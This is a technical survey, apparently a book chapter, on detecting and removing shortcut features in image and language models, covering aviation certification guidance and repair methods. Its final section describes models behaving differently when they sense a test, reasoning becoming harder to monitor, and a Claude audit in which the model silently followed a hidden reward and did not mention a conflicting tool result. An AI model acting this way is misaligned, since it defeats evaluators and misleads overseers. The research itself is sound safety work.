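Detect depends on how well the generator keeps properties apart, and no generator does so perfectly. If a channel clearly changes the glasses and slightly changes something else, Chen and colleagues count the channel as relevant and ignore the slight change. This is reasonable when that change is a bit of shading, but it can hide a shortcut. A generator trained only on pictures from the development farms might have a single channel for "cow on grass", which Detect would count as relevant. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from generators trained on larger collections of pictures, but the generator must still be able to draw a cow in a barn.

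The vision-language model is another weak point. Chen and colleagues left out the relevance step for a classifier of 78 dog breeds because telling breeds apart takes expert knowledge. They also left it out for a car detector, because the generator draws only cars and so no change should make the detector miss one. The detector's most influential features included colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint.

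Because Detect never inspects the tested model's hidden features, it can show that the answer depends on eyebrow height but not where in the network this happens. But it can also reveal a dependence that runs through neurons nobody has labeled. A developer could link the dependence to specific neurons by running the pairs of faces through the model and checking which neurons change most.

### Counting active neurons

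Other testing methods do use the tested model's own activations. Engineers who test ordinary software check that their tests have run every line of code. That is no help with a neural network, which runs the same code for every input, so DeepXplore, a testing tool that Pei and colleagues presented in 2017, counted neurons instead:

coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds a cutoff on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

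DeepXplore searches for inputs that raise this number and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the search needs no labels.

The toy cow classifier shows the problem with using coverage as a goal. One picture of a cow on grass activates both the shape neuron and the grass neuron. Coverage is 100% and the answer is correct, so nothing prompts the developer to test a picture of a cow in a barn. Comparing several networks would not help either if they had all trained on pictures from the same farms, because they would probably share the shortcut and give the same answer.

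Experiments on real networks were also discouraging. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that test sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and pushed the predictions towards a few classes. Researchers have since looked for more meaningful measures than the number of active neurons.

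### Weighting features with a Bayesian network

*Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2022) proposes extracting a few hidden features from each of several layers and dividing each feature's range into intervals, such as "below 2" and "2 or more". A test set should then cover every interval, and a missed interval should count for more if its feature is important.

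To measure importance, they build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every feature is a node with a table of probabilities. The table lists how likely each interval is, given the intervals of the features in the layer before. They fill in the tables from the training data, so the finished diagram gives a probability for any combination of intervals. Then they take the training examples, move one feature to a neighbouring interval in each, and compare the probabilities before and after. If d is the distance between these two sets of probabilities for feature f, the weight is

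w_f = exp(d_f) / Σ exp(d)

with the sum taken over all the features. The weights add up to 1.

In Alshareef and colleagues' example with six features, distances based on correlation run from 0.142 to 0.448. The resulting weights, between 0.14 and 0.19, barely separate the features, since equal weights would be 0.17. Alshareef and colleagues list ten distances and leave the choice open. With the sum of absolute differences, the same experiment gives distances from 150 to 360, and the formula assigns practically all the weight to one feature, which is not the one ranked first under correlation. With the mean squared error, every distance is below 0.000003 and all six weights are equal. A developer can therefore get very different rankings from the same data, and would need an independent reason to prefer one.

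The weights also measure how much rarer a combination of features becomes when one feature is changed, rather than how much that feature influences the answer. Suppose the cow classifier computed shape in one layer and grass in the next. The two agree in 95% of the training pictures, so changing either one makes a common combination rarer by the same amount. Shape and grass would get equal weights, even though grass alone decides every answer. The method is better suited to finding combinations that are rare in the training data, such as a cow without grass, and these are worth testing.

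### From written requirements to neurons

Aviation engineers have to trace every written requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it and to the tests that check it. This tracing fails for a neural network because the requirements refer to things like runways and weather, while the network contains only weights. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2023), by a group that included researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, tries to make it possible again.

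People first label a set of pictures with the properties that the requirements mention. A decision-tree learning algorithm then looks for rules that predict each label from the activations. For the cow classifier, a rule might be "if neuron 212 is above 0.5, there is grass". The developer checks on new pictures how often the rule is right and how many of the pictures with grass it identifies.

If the classifier is required to recognise cows on any ground, the developer can now check whether the tests include pictures to which the grass rule does not apply. When the classifier fails, the rules that apply to the failed pictures may point to the cause. A verification tool can also use a rule as a precondition and try to prove a property of all activations that satisfy it. Gopinath and colleagues tried this approach on a network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line while taxiing and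 on an object detector for road traffic, and presented the results as initial evidence.

A good rule, like a successful probe, shows only that the network encodes grass. A developer who wants to cite the rule to support a requirement should therefore add an intervention.

### What EASA asks for

Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024) sets out the most specific expectations about looking inside a network. It is not binding, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. Three of its objectives concern explanations during development.

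Under EXP-01, the applicant should list everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, such as engineers, authorities and accident investigators, with their roles and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant should describe what each of them needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help to detect residual bias in the model, and support the absence of unintended behaviours. Under EXP-03, the applicant should identify and document the methods that meet these needs. A grass feature in a cow classifier would count as residual bias, and the false alarm on a sheep as an unintended behaviour.

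EASA's examples of methods for explaining a whole model are generated pictures, maximally activating inputs (the existing pictures that most activate part of the network) and filter visualisation (a layer's weight patterns shown as small pictures). EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects them to change with research.

All three come from a study that EASA carried out with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. In it, Cima and colleagues rate filter pictures and generated inputs as useful sanity checks but not guarantees, and warn that methods applied blindly can create false confidence. Noisy patterns in the first layer's filters can show that a network has trained too little, but clean patterns do not show that it has trained enough. Someone can generate any number of pictures and notice only those that fit their expectations. Ordinary testing should already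 have caught any error that the maximally activating inputs reveal.

A sanity check found that one of Daedalean's networks, trained to detect aircraft, had identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training pictures included R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a part shaped much like a cone. The developer can use this finding to write a test with cones of several sizes and colours on the apron. It is also a reason to add pictures of cones to the training data.

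Cima and colleagues would use such methods mainly to check the data. They retell the folklore story of a tank detector that had learned to recognize the time of day. Its data broke the simple requirement that each time of day be equally common with and without a tank. For the cow classifier, the corresponding requirement would be to list ground cover as an operating condition and include cows and other animals on every kind of ground. Someone would have to suspect that the classifier relied on grass before writing that requirement, and raising this suspicion may be the most useful thing a feature search contributes to an approval.

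They compare the exercise to a statistical test. The starting hypothesis is that the model uses the data in a way that doesn't match the conditions of use, and the developer collects evidence until they can reject the hypothesis. This works only if the search would probably find a shortcut if one existed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of relying on a shortcut, and the search finds 60% of existing shortcuts and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model relies on a shortcut is still 0.2/0.7, or 29%. The "absence of unintended behaviours" in EXP-02 is therefore a goal that the suggested methods can support but not establish.

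EXP-03 also applies again if a developer wants to install an approved model on a different aircraft, use it for a new application or change the environment in which it was developed. For the cow classifier, this would mean a new search, or at least new tests, when the camera moves to a farm with barns.

### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, and a further proposal will adapt them to individual fields of aviation. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

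EASA described the proposal in a trade magazine piece, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The proposal covers the verification of performance and robustness, unintended behaviour, and behaviour on data from outside the intended conditions. It also limits how critical an AI system's function may be at first, and rules out learning during operation. This last restriction matters for evidence about features because a model that kept learning could acquire a new shortcut after approval, whereas a frozen model keeps the features the developer examined until the next documented update.

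EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* for comment in June 2026. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI, and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

For a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) drew up questions that an authority could ask an applicant. They include whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how it connects to the safety assessment, and how the applicant has verified that the model generalises and is robust. None of them mentions hidden features. A developer who found an edge case by searching the network can answer the first question better than one who guessed at edge cases, but the answer still consists of test results.

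The EU's AI Act is similarly general. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It also requires resilience to errors and faults in the system and its surroundings and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to prepare technical documentation before release, including the main design choices, the training data, the testing procedures, the metrics for robustness, and signed and dated test reports.

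The grass test would fit the Act's requirements well because it has a threshold fixed in advance and a dated record, although the Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness and does not require anyone to inspect neurons. Most of these requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 obliges the EU to take them into account when it writes aviation rules, which is why EASA presents its proposal as a response to the Act.

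### Feature evidence in a safety argument

A safety argument starts from a claim, such as "the classifier mislabels at most 5% of animals on any farm within its declared conditions", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. One smaller claim might be that the classifier's answer does not depend on the ground. The developer can support this with the pairs of pictures and with an ablation showing that the classifier no longer depends on the grass neuron. If the two results conflict, something is wrong with the pictures, the label or the ablation, and the developer finds this out before the authority does.

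Feature evidence can also justify the choice of tests. An authority may reasonably ask why the developer tested ground cover and not the colour of the fences. The developer can answer that grass had the highest relevance of all the features they could name, and fences had almost none. This is a better reason than having thought of grass. The relevance scores don't show how much of the classifier's behaviour the named features account for, so the developer should state that figure too.

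Finding and addressing hidden features does not replace testing on representative data. A developer who has dealt with grass, carts and watermarks still does not know the error rate on a new farm, because the model may rely on other features that have not been found. However, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a large input space, so testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives.

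Formal verification can cover every input in a region because it proves a property mathematically instead of testing samples. The tool Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. But the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network, which in practice limits such proofs to small regions around particular inputs.

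Hidden features could make a proof easier by shortening the part of the network it has to cover. Suppose a retrained cow classifier computes the score s + 0.4g − 0.7. A cow scores 0.3 without grass and 0.7 with it, and another animal scores −0.7 or −0.3, so grass can never change the answer. This calculation covers every possible picture, provided that s is 1 for every cow and 0 for every other animal. Developers would again need tests to check whether the shape neuron behaves that way in a dark barn.

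## Does removing an unwanted feature make the model robust?

Removing a feature can also test whether it caused the model's errors. If the grass feature causes the cow classifier's errors, those errors should stop once the developer removes the feature. The developer has to check this on pictures where relying on grass leads to the wrong answer, such as those of cows in barns.

If the errors stop after the developer removes the feature and changes nothing else, the diagnosis was probably right. If they continue, the diagnosis may have been wrong, or the developer may have removed only part of the feature.

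### The melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues tried this on a VGG-16 network trained to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions in close-up photographs. They first audited it with SemanticLens, using a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. The concepts they treated as valid followed the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving) and included "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". They treated hairs, rulers, plasters and red skin, among others, as spurious.

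The audit found that neuron 403 responded to the scale bar on a ruler, neuron 508 to blue plasters and neuron 272 to red skin. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "other", and scale bars counted slightly more towards "melanoma". The model might therefore miss a melanoma in a patient with a plaster.

Dreyer and colleagues then compared two repairs. In the first, they pruned 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output and left the rest of the network unchanged. In the second, they deleted the training pictures with artefacts, which they found using the pictures that most activated the suspect neurons. They then retrained the network while pasting artefacts onto randomly chosen pictures, so that a plaster no longer indicated either diagnosis.

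Both repairs raised accuracy on pictures without artefacts. The gain was largest for melanoma, where Dreyer and colleagues report in their text the same rise for both repairs, from 71.4% to 72.8%. On this evidence, a developer might choose pruning because it takes fewer resources.

The difference appeared when they pasted rulers and plasters cut from real photographs into clean test pictures, and gave pictures a red tint. The pruned model was only slightly less sensitive to these artefacts than the original. The tint still reduced its accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by over 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity.

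The fall on non-melanoma pictures is odd, because extra red should have helped the network on those pictures if it treats red skin as evidence for "other". However, the tint also covers the lesion and reduces the contrast of the whole picture by 30%, so the network may have been reacting to something other than red skin. The test also favours the retrained model, which had been trained on pictures with pasted artefacts. Real photographs of melanomas beside plasters would be a better test, but the test set had none.

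Retraining works better than pruning here, but it changes every weight in the network, so its success doesn't show that the 40 neurons caused the problem. Pruning tests whether they did more directly, and its failure suggests that those neurons were at most part of the cause.

### Why pruning can leave a shortcut in place

Suppose the cow classifier spreads grass over ten neurons, each with a weight of 0.2, instead of keeping it in one neuron with a weight of 2. The developer recognises four of them and fixes each at its mean of 0.5. The score becomes

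s + 1.2g − 1.1

A cow in a barn scores −0.1 and a sheep on grass scores 0.1, so the classifier still gets both wrong. Fixing six neurons instead changes the score to s + 0.8g − 0.9, and the classifier gets every answer right. Pruning may therefore have no visible effect until the developer has found more than half of the feature.

The melanoma network may have had this problem, since VGG-16 networks contain many polysemantic neurons and the developer can prune only neurons with a recognisable label. Setting neurons to zero may itself have done harm, as it did with grass in the toy classifier. Pruning also cannot strengthen the features that should replace the shortcut.

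In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested removal with much better information than most developers have. They had a computer-drawn outline of the bird in every Waterbirds training picture. For each neuron in the last layer of three pretrained networks, they measured how much its activation depended on the bird and how much on the background. They then trained a new linear classifier on only the neurons that depended most on the bird.

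With a ResNet-50, keeping 100 of 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. With RegNetY, a larger network, keeping 350 neurons raised it from 83.5% to 88.0%. With DINOv2, keeping 100 neurons lowered it from 88.5% to 79.8%, and keeping 700 made no difference. Darbinyan and colleagues think that DINOv2's neurons each mix information about the bird and the background, so dropping any of them discards some of both.

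They therefore trained a linear autoencoder to rewrite the activations in three parts: one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background, and a remainder needed for reconstruction. Training used equal numbers of each combination of bird and background and penalised statistical dependence between the first two parts. A classifier that used only the 20 main directions of the bird part reached 81.7% accuracy in the worst group for the ResNet-50, 90.4% for RegNetY and 94.0% for DINOv2. The DINOv2 result is close to the 94.6% reached by a classifier trained on balanced data, which shows that the bird and background information in DINOv2 was separable, though not by individual neurons. This method requires someone to label the background of every training picture.

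### Retraining only the last layer

A simpler repair keeps the hidden features and changes how the network weighs them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) discards the last layer and fits a logistic regression to the remaining activations, using a small set of pictures in which the cue and the label are unrelated. Retraining on such a set would change the cow classifier's score from s + 2g − 1.5 to something like s − 0.5. The developer has to know that grass is the problem in order to balance the pictures, but doesn't have to find the grass neurons.

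This works only if the network has already learned the core feature. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. When the background matched the bird in 95% of training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary pictures and 93.7% on grey. When the background always matched, accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary pictures and 94% on grey. Even then, the network had learned the features needed to recognise the birds, but the background outweighed them in its predictions on ordinary pictures.

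These networks were first trained on ImageNet, so they may have already learned features of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut, and the bottom half showed the harder core feature. When the shortcut matched the core feature in every training picture, the networks' accuracy in the worst group was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the core feature for digits and clothing, but not for photographs of cars and trucks. When the two halves matched in 99% of the pictures, it could recover all three. This fits the XOR proof, which also concerned a nearly perfect shortcut.

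On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, accuracy for the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. MultiNLI showed a smaller gain, from 65.9% to 74.7%. These results match or approach those of methods that retrain the whole network with the cue labelled in every training example. Dreyer and colleagues did not report trying this on the melanoma network, although it would have shown whether the network's existing features were good enough.

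### Subtracting what the cue contributes

SpuFix, from Neuhaus and colleagues, needs no balanced pictures. It builds on their search for ImageNet cues such as the bird feeder, which splits a class score into contributions αₗ from different directions. Once a person has marked some directions as spurious, SpuFix removes their positive contributions:

new score = score − Σ max(αₗ, 0)

The sum includes only the marked directions. To repair a different classifier, SpuFix finds the direction in that classifier's last layer that varies most closely with αₗ across the training pictures of the class. This requires no new labelling, so the 13 hours of inspection don't have to be repeated.

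The method measures each contribution relative to the class average, which limits what it can repair. Suppose a cue adds w to the score and appears in a share p of the class's training pictures. When the cue is present, its contribution is w(1 − p), so SpuFix subtracts only that amount. About 15% of hummingbird pictures clearly show a feeder, so SpuFix would remove about 85% of the feeder's effect. Grass appears in 95% of the cow pictures, so SpuFix would remove only 5% of its effect. The score for a sheep on grass would drop from 0.5 to 0.4, and the sheep would still be classified as a cow. The score for a cow in a barn would stay at −0.5, because SpuFix leaves negative contributions alone. SpuFix therefore suits cues that appear in a minority of a class's pictures, and the cow classifier needs a different repair.

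In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared SpuFix with removing a single SAE feature per class. They trained SAEs on every layer of a vision transformer, then traced which features led to the prediction for one picture containing a known cue. In a picture of a freight car with graffiti, features for graffiti, containers and wheels in one layer all fed a "freight car" feature in the next. A person picked out the graffiti feature, and the researchers ablated it.

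Across seven ImageNet classes, this raised the AUC for telling real members of the class from pictures of the cue alone from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, which uses all of a class's training pictures, reached 0.917, so one well-chosen feature gave about four fifths of its gain. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.1 points with either method. But the AUC covers only cues without the object, so it doesn't show whether the network got better at recognising freight cars without graffiti.

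### Muting SAE features

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, report worst-group accuracy. They train an SAE on the activations of the layer before the output, then use a small set of pictures labelled for whether the cue is present to find the 1% of SAE features that correlate most strongly with it. They set those features to zero, decode the rest and pass the result to the original last layer, without changing the classifier itself.

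One of their tests resembles the melanoma case. In their skin-lesion data, half of the benign training pictures showed a coloured plaster, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones did. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures recognised 33.5% of the malignant lesions shown with a plaster. With 25 labelled pictures from each combination of diagnosis and plaster, muting raised this to 74.9%. Retraining the last layer on the same 100 pictures instead lowered it from 33.5% to 20.6%, probably because 100 examples are too few to fit a weight for each of 2,048 neurons. With 200 pictures per group, last-layer retraining reached 73.0%, and muting was barely better.

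Muting also worked when only benign pictures had labels, giving 74.3%. A developer who has photographs of benign moles with and without plasters, but none of melanomas with plasters, could still use muting.

The results were weaker for AlexNet, an older network. With 25 pictures per group, muting raised worst-group accuracy on skin lesions from 38.6% to 52.8%. On Waterbirds, muting raised it from 20.2% to 41.2%, but retraining the last layer raised it to 58.4%. The test sets held only 100 pictures per group, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

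It is unclear why muting succeeded with plasters when pruning had largely failed. SAE features may separate plasters from skin better than single neurons do. But the networks and tests also differed. Dreyer and colleagues measured the response to artefacts they had added to clean pictures. Using SAE features also doesn't guarantee success, since removing background features in the earlier CLIP experiment added only about two points in the worst group on Waterbirds.

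*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) splits the final representation of several vision models into components. It then sets the ten components most associated with location, but not with birds, to their averages over the Waterbirds dataset instead of to zero. This raised both worst-group and average accuracy for every model, without retraining.

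### Blocking the shortcut while the model trains

All these repairs start after the network has learned the shortcut. GRASP, a method from May 2026, tries to stop a model from learning one during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) test it on language models in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*.

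They first fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a correction ΔW to add to it. They then compute the strongest single pattern in each correction. It consists of an input direction v, to which the change responds, and an output direction u, along which it acts. Finally they discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start. At every step, they remove the part of the gradient g that would rebuild the pattern:

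g ← g − (uᵀgv) · uvᵀ

The original model keeps whatever it already stored along these directions. Nobody has to label the cue, but the strongest pattern has to be the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that with enough data, the match between the computed pattern and the true spurious one is at least

1 − 2m / (a√r)

where 1 is a perfect match, a is the strength of the spurious signal, m is that of the task, and r is the number of separate directions over which the task spreads. If the spurious signal is five times as strong and the task has 25 directions, the match is at least 0.92. The cow classifier learns one simple rule, so r is 1. With equally strong signals the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing, and GRASP might block the shape of the cow instead of the grass.

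The first experiment used a model fine-tuned to write insecure code. This fine-tuning also makes the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Writing insecure code is the task, and the harmful persona is the spurious feature. GRASP reduced harmful answers from 59.1% to zero, or from 4.0% to zero when incoherent answers were excluded. Performance on the coding task fell from 93.9% to 92.3%. A second experiment used financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of the posts leaned right. Fine-tuning raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics by 0.137, and GRASP reduced this increase to 0.061. None of the experiments had labelled groups, so there is no worst-group accuracy to compare with the image results.

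### Using features to preserve robustness

Fine-tuning can also damage features that were making a model robust. CLIP handles unusual pictures fairly well before fine-tuning. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* that ordinary fine-tuning raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet, which include sketches and other renditions, from 59.5% to 59.1%. Only 19% of the SAE features active before fine-tuning remained active afterwards.

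Their method, SAE-FT, trains an SAE on the original model and freezes it. During fine-tuning it adds two penalties to the loss:

λ₁ · ‖Δr − W_dec Δf‖² + λ₂ · (average activation of newly active features)

Here Δr is the change in a picture's embedding, and Δf is the change in its SAE features. The first penalty discourages changes that the SAE's directions cannot express. The second discourages activating features that were inactive for that picture in the original model, but it does not penalize strengthening or weakening features that were already active. For one picture of a pirate ship, the strongest feature was for schooners in the original model and for pirate ships after SAE-FT.

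SAE-FT reached 82.9% on ImageNet and an average of 64.6% on the shifted versions. Penalising only the size of Δr gave 82.8% and 64.5%, and Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the gain over this simpler penalty is marginal. Most of the robustness seems to come from keeping the embeddings close to the original ones, whether or not the developer knows what features they contain. On satellite images, the two methods tied at 42.8% in the worst group, compared with 40.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On wildlife camera photographs, SAE-FT scored higher on shifted data, at 38.1 against 34.7 on a measure that weights all species equally, though its result varied by 1.6 between runs.

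SAE-FT is not designed to remove shortcuts. If the grass feature is already active in a picture of a cow, fine-tuning can strengthen that feature without incurring the second penalty.

### How the repairs compare

| Repair | What the developer must supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New last layer (Kirichenko and colleagues) | A small balanced set with labelled backgrounds | Waterbirds worst group: 74.9% to 92.9% |
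| Muted SAE features (Ahsan and colleagues) | 25 labelled pictures per group | Waterbirds worst group: 67.9% to 83.3% |
| Dropped neurons (Darbinyan and colleagues) | An outline of the bird in every training picture | Waterbirds worst group: 60.2% to 67.7% |
| Separated bird and background (Darbinyan and colleagues) | The background of every training picture | Waterbirds worst group: 60.2% to 81.7% |
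| SpuFix (Neuhaus and colleagues) | A person to mark spurious directions | AUC for seven classes: 0.854 to 0.917 |
| One SAE feature per class (Kim, Kim and colleagues) | One picture with the cue, and a person to pick the feature | AUC for seven classes: 0.854 to 0.904 |
| GRASP (Gilligan-Lee and colleagues) | No labels, but a second fine-tuning run | Harmful answers: 59.1% to 0% |

The Waterbirds rows all use a ResNet-50, but Darbinyan and colleagues kept a network trained on ImageNet fixed, while the other two groups started with networks they had fine-tuned on Waterbirds. The table therefore can't rank the methods precisely. It suggests that a developer with a few hundred balanced pictures should try a new last layer first, and that muting is most useful when labels are scarce.

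### What a repair can cost

Removing a shortcut that helps on the training data usually lowers average accuracy on similar data. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. These averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they give the most weight to cases where the shortcut works. In a region where unusual backgrounds are more common, the retrained model would have the higher average accuracy.

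Retraining on the balancing pictures can also lower accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures with their textures replaced, so that it would rely less on texture. The share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Mixing in ordinary pictures kept accuracy at 74.5% and still raised the share of shape-based decisions to 30.6%.

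Removing a feature while a model is in use can also disrupt legitimate behaviour. In an experiment with a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues removed the spurious direction from the activations each time the model answered. Harmful answers to general questions became rare, but the model refused to answer 65 of 800 questions, compared with 10 under GRASP. Its score on the medical task it was trained for also fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5.

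A model can also replace one shortcut with another, or find a new way to encode the old one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested a variant of GRASP that took the spurious direction from labelled examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.0% after one pass through the insecure-code data to 9.8% after two, which they attribute to the model encoding the persona along new directions. A developer who tested only after the first pass would have missed this increase.

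The cow classifier could do the same if the developer deleted its grass neuron and retrained it on the old pictures. Relying on anything else common in pasture, such as fences, would still improve its accuracy on those pictures. Balancing the pictures for grass alone would not help if fences still appeared more often with cows. So after any retraining, the developer needs to search the new network for features again, as well as rerun the test for grass.

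## What do these methods find in large language models?

A cow classifier has one task, so a developer can count its errors. A large language model generates text one token at a time, and people use it to write letters, repair software or ask about an illness. Most of these requests have no single right answer, and no test set covers everything users might type. Ranking methods like Adversarial Concept Search can suggest what to test first, but someone has to list the concepts beforehand. Developers therefore also measure behaviour, such as how often a model deletes files without permission, and ask whether the model will behave the same way in use as it does in testing.

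In the four-part definition of robustness, the target is now the rate of a behaviour, and one modifier is whether the situation is a test or real. Tests of dangerous behaviour use invented situations, and a model can respond to signs of a test as the cow classifier responds to grass. Suppose a model never deletes the files when its activations encode "this is a test", and deletes them in 5% of other cases. If its activations encode this in 95% of tests, the developer measures a deletion rate of 0.25%. If they encode it in only 1% of situations in real use, the rate there is 4.95%.

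Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of trouble, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Information that a model leaves out of its text may still be in its activations.

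### Turning activations into text

Neurons and SAE features need labels before anyone can use them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation vector directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for several Claude models. Each NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study, and works as follows:

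1. The researchers run a text through the model under study and record the activation vector h of one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers. They scale it to length 1.
2. The *activation verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The *activation reconstructor*, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z without access to h and computes a vector ĥ.
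4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

Like an SAE, an NLA minimises this squared error, but it rebuilds h from words instead of a few directions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser outputs words, which training can't adjust by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It generates descriptions, and training makes those that lead to a better reconstruction more likely.

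The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8, so the descriptions fail to convey between a fifth and two fifths of the variation.

This objective doesn't reward truth or even readable sentences, so the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of ordinary texts, in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be processing at a given point in the text. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers also tested the finished NLAs by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing them or translating them into French.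 Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the sentences' ordinary meaning.

The descriptions still contain many false statements, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. Anyone can check such claims against the text, but a claim that the model is hiding something is much harder to check. The verbaliser, itself a language model, could have guessed it from the kind of situation described. A developer needs evidence from outside the NLA before trusting such a claim.

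### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. That word did not seem to be the cause, because the NLA descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before it, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions kept naming the language of the coming answer long before the answer began, and hardly ever named another.

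This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's first language from slight hints and answer in it. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs. This strongly supports the descriptions, because invented ones would be unlikely to lead to a specific fault that turned out to exist. Retraining without those pairs would directly test whether they caused the switching.

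Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour follows. In an artificial experiment on Opus 4.6, the instructions that come before the user's message contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The descriptions did mention the reward, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in them, ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. They added this difference, Δ, to the activation vector of a single token in the formula:

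h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and all its answers were still numbers. Since the edit only turned a reward into a penalty, the model must have used the information about the reward to choose its answer. The behaviour is fragile, though. It changes with small details of the prompt, and the experiment appears not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

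A similar edit, from "rabbit" to "mouse", changed the rhyme in a couplet about half the time. This is weaker evidence that the model had planned the rhyme, because adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write that word.

Other findings rest on weaker evidence. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph, which uses slopes to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an answer, supported this explanation. It estimated a larger contribution from a feature for numbers ending in 91 than from one for numbers ending in 92. However, neither method tested the explanation by intervening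 on the model. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

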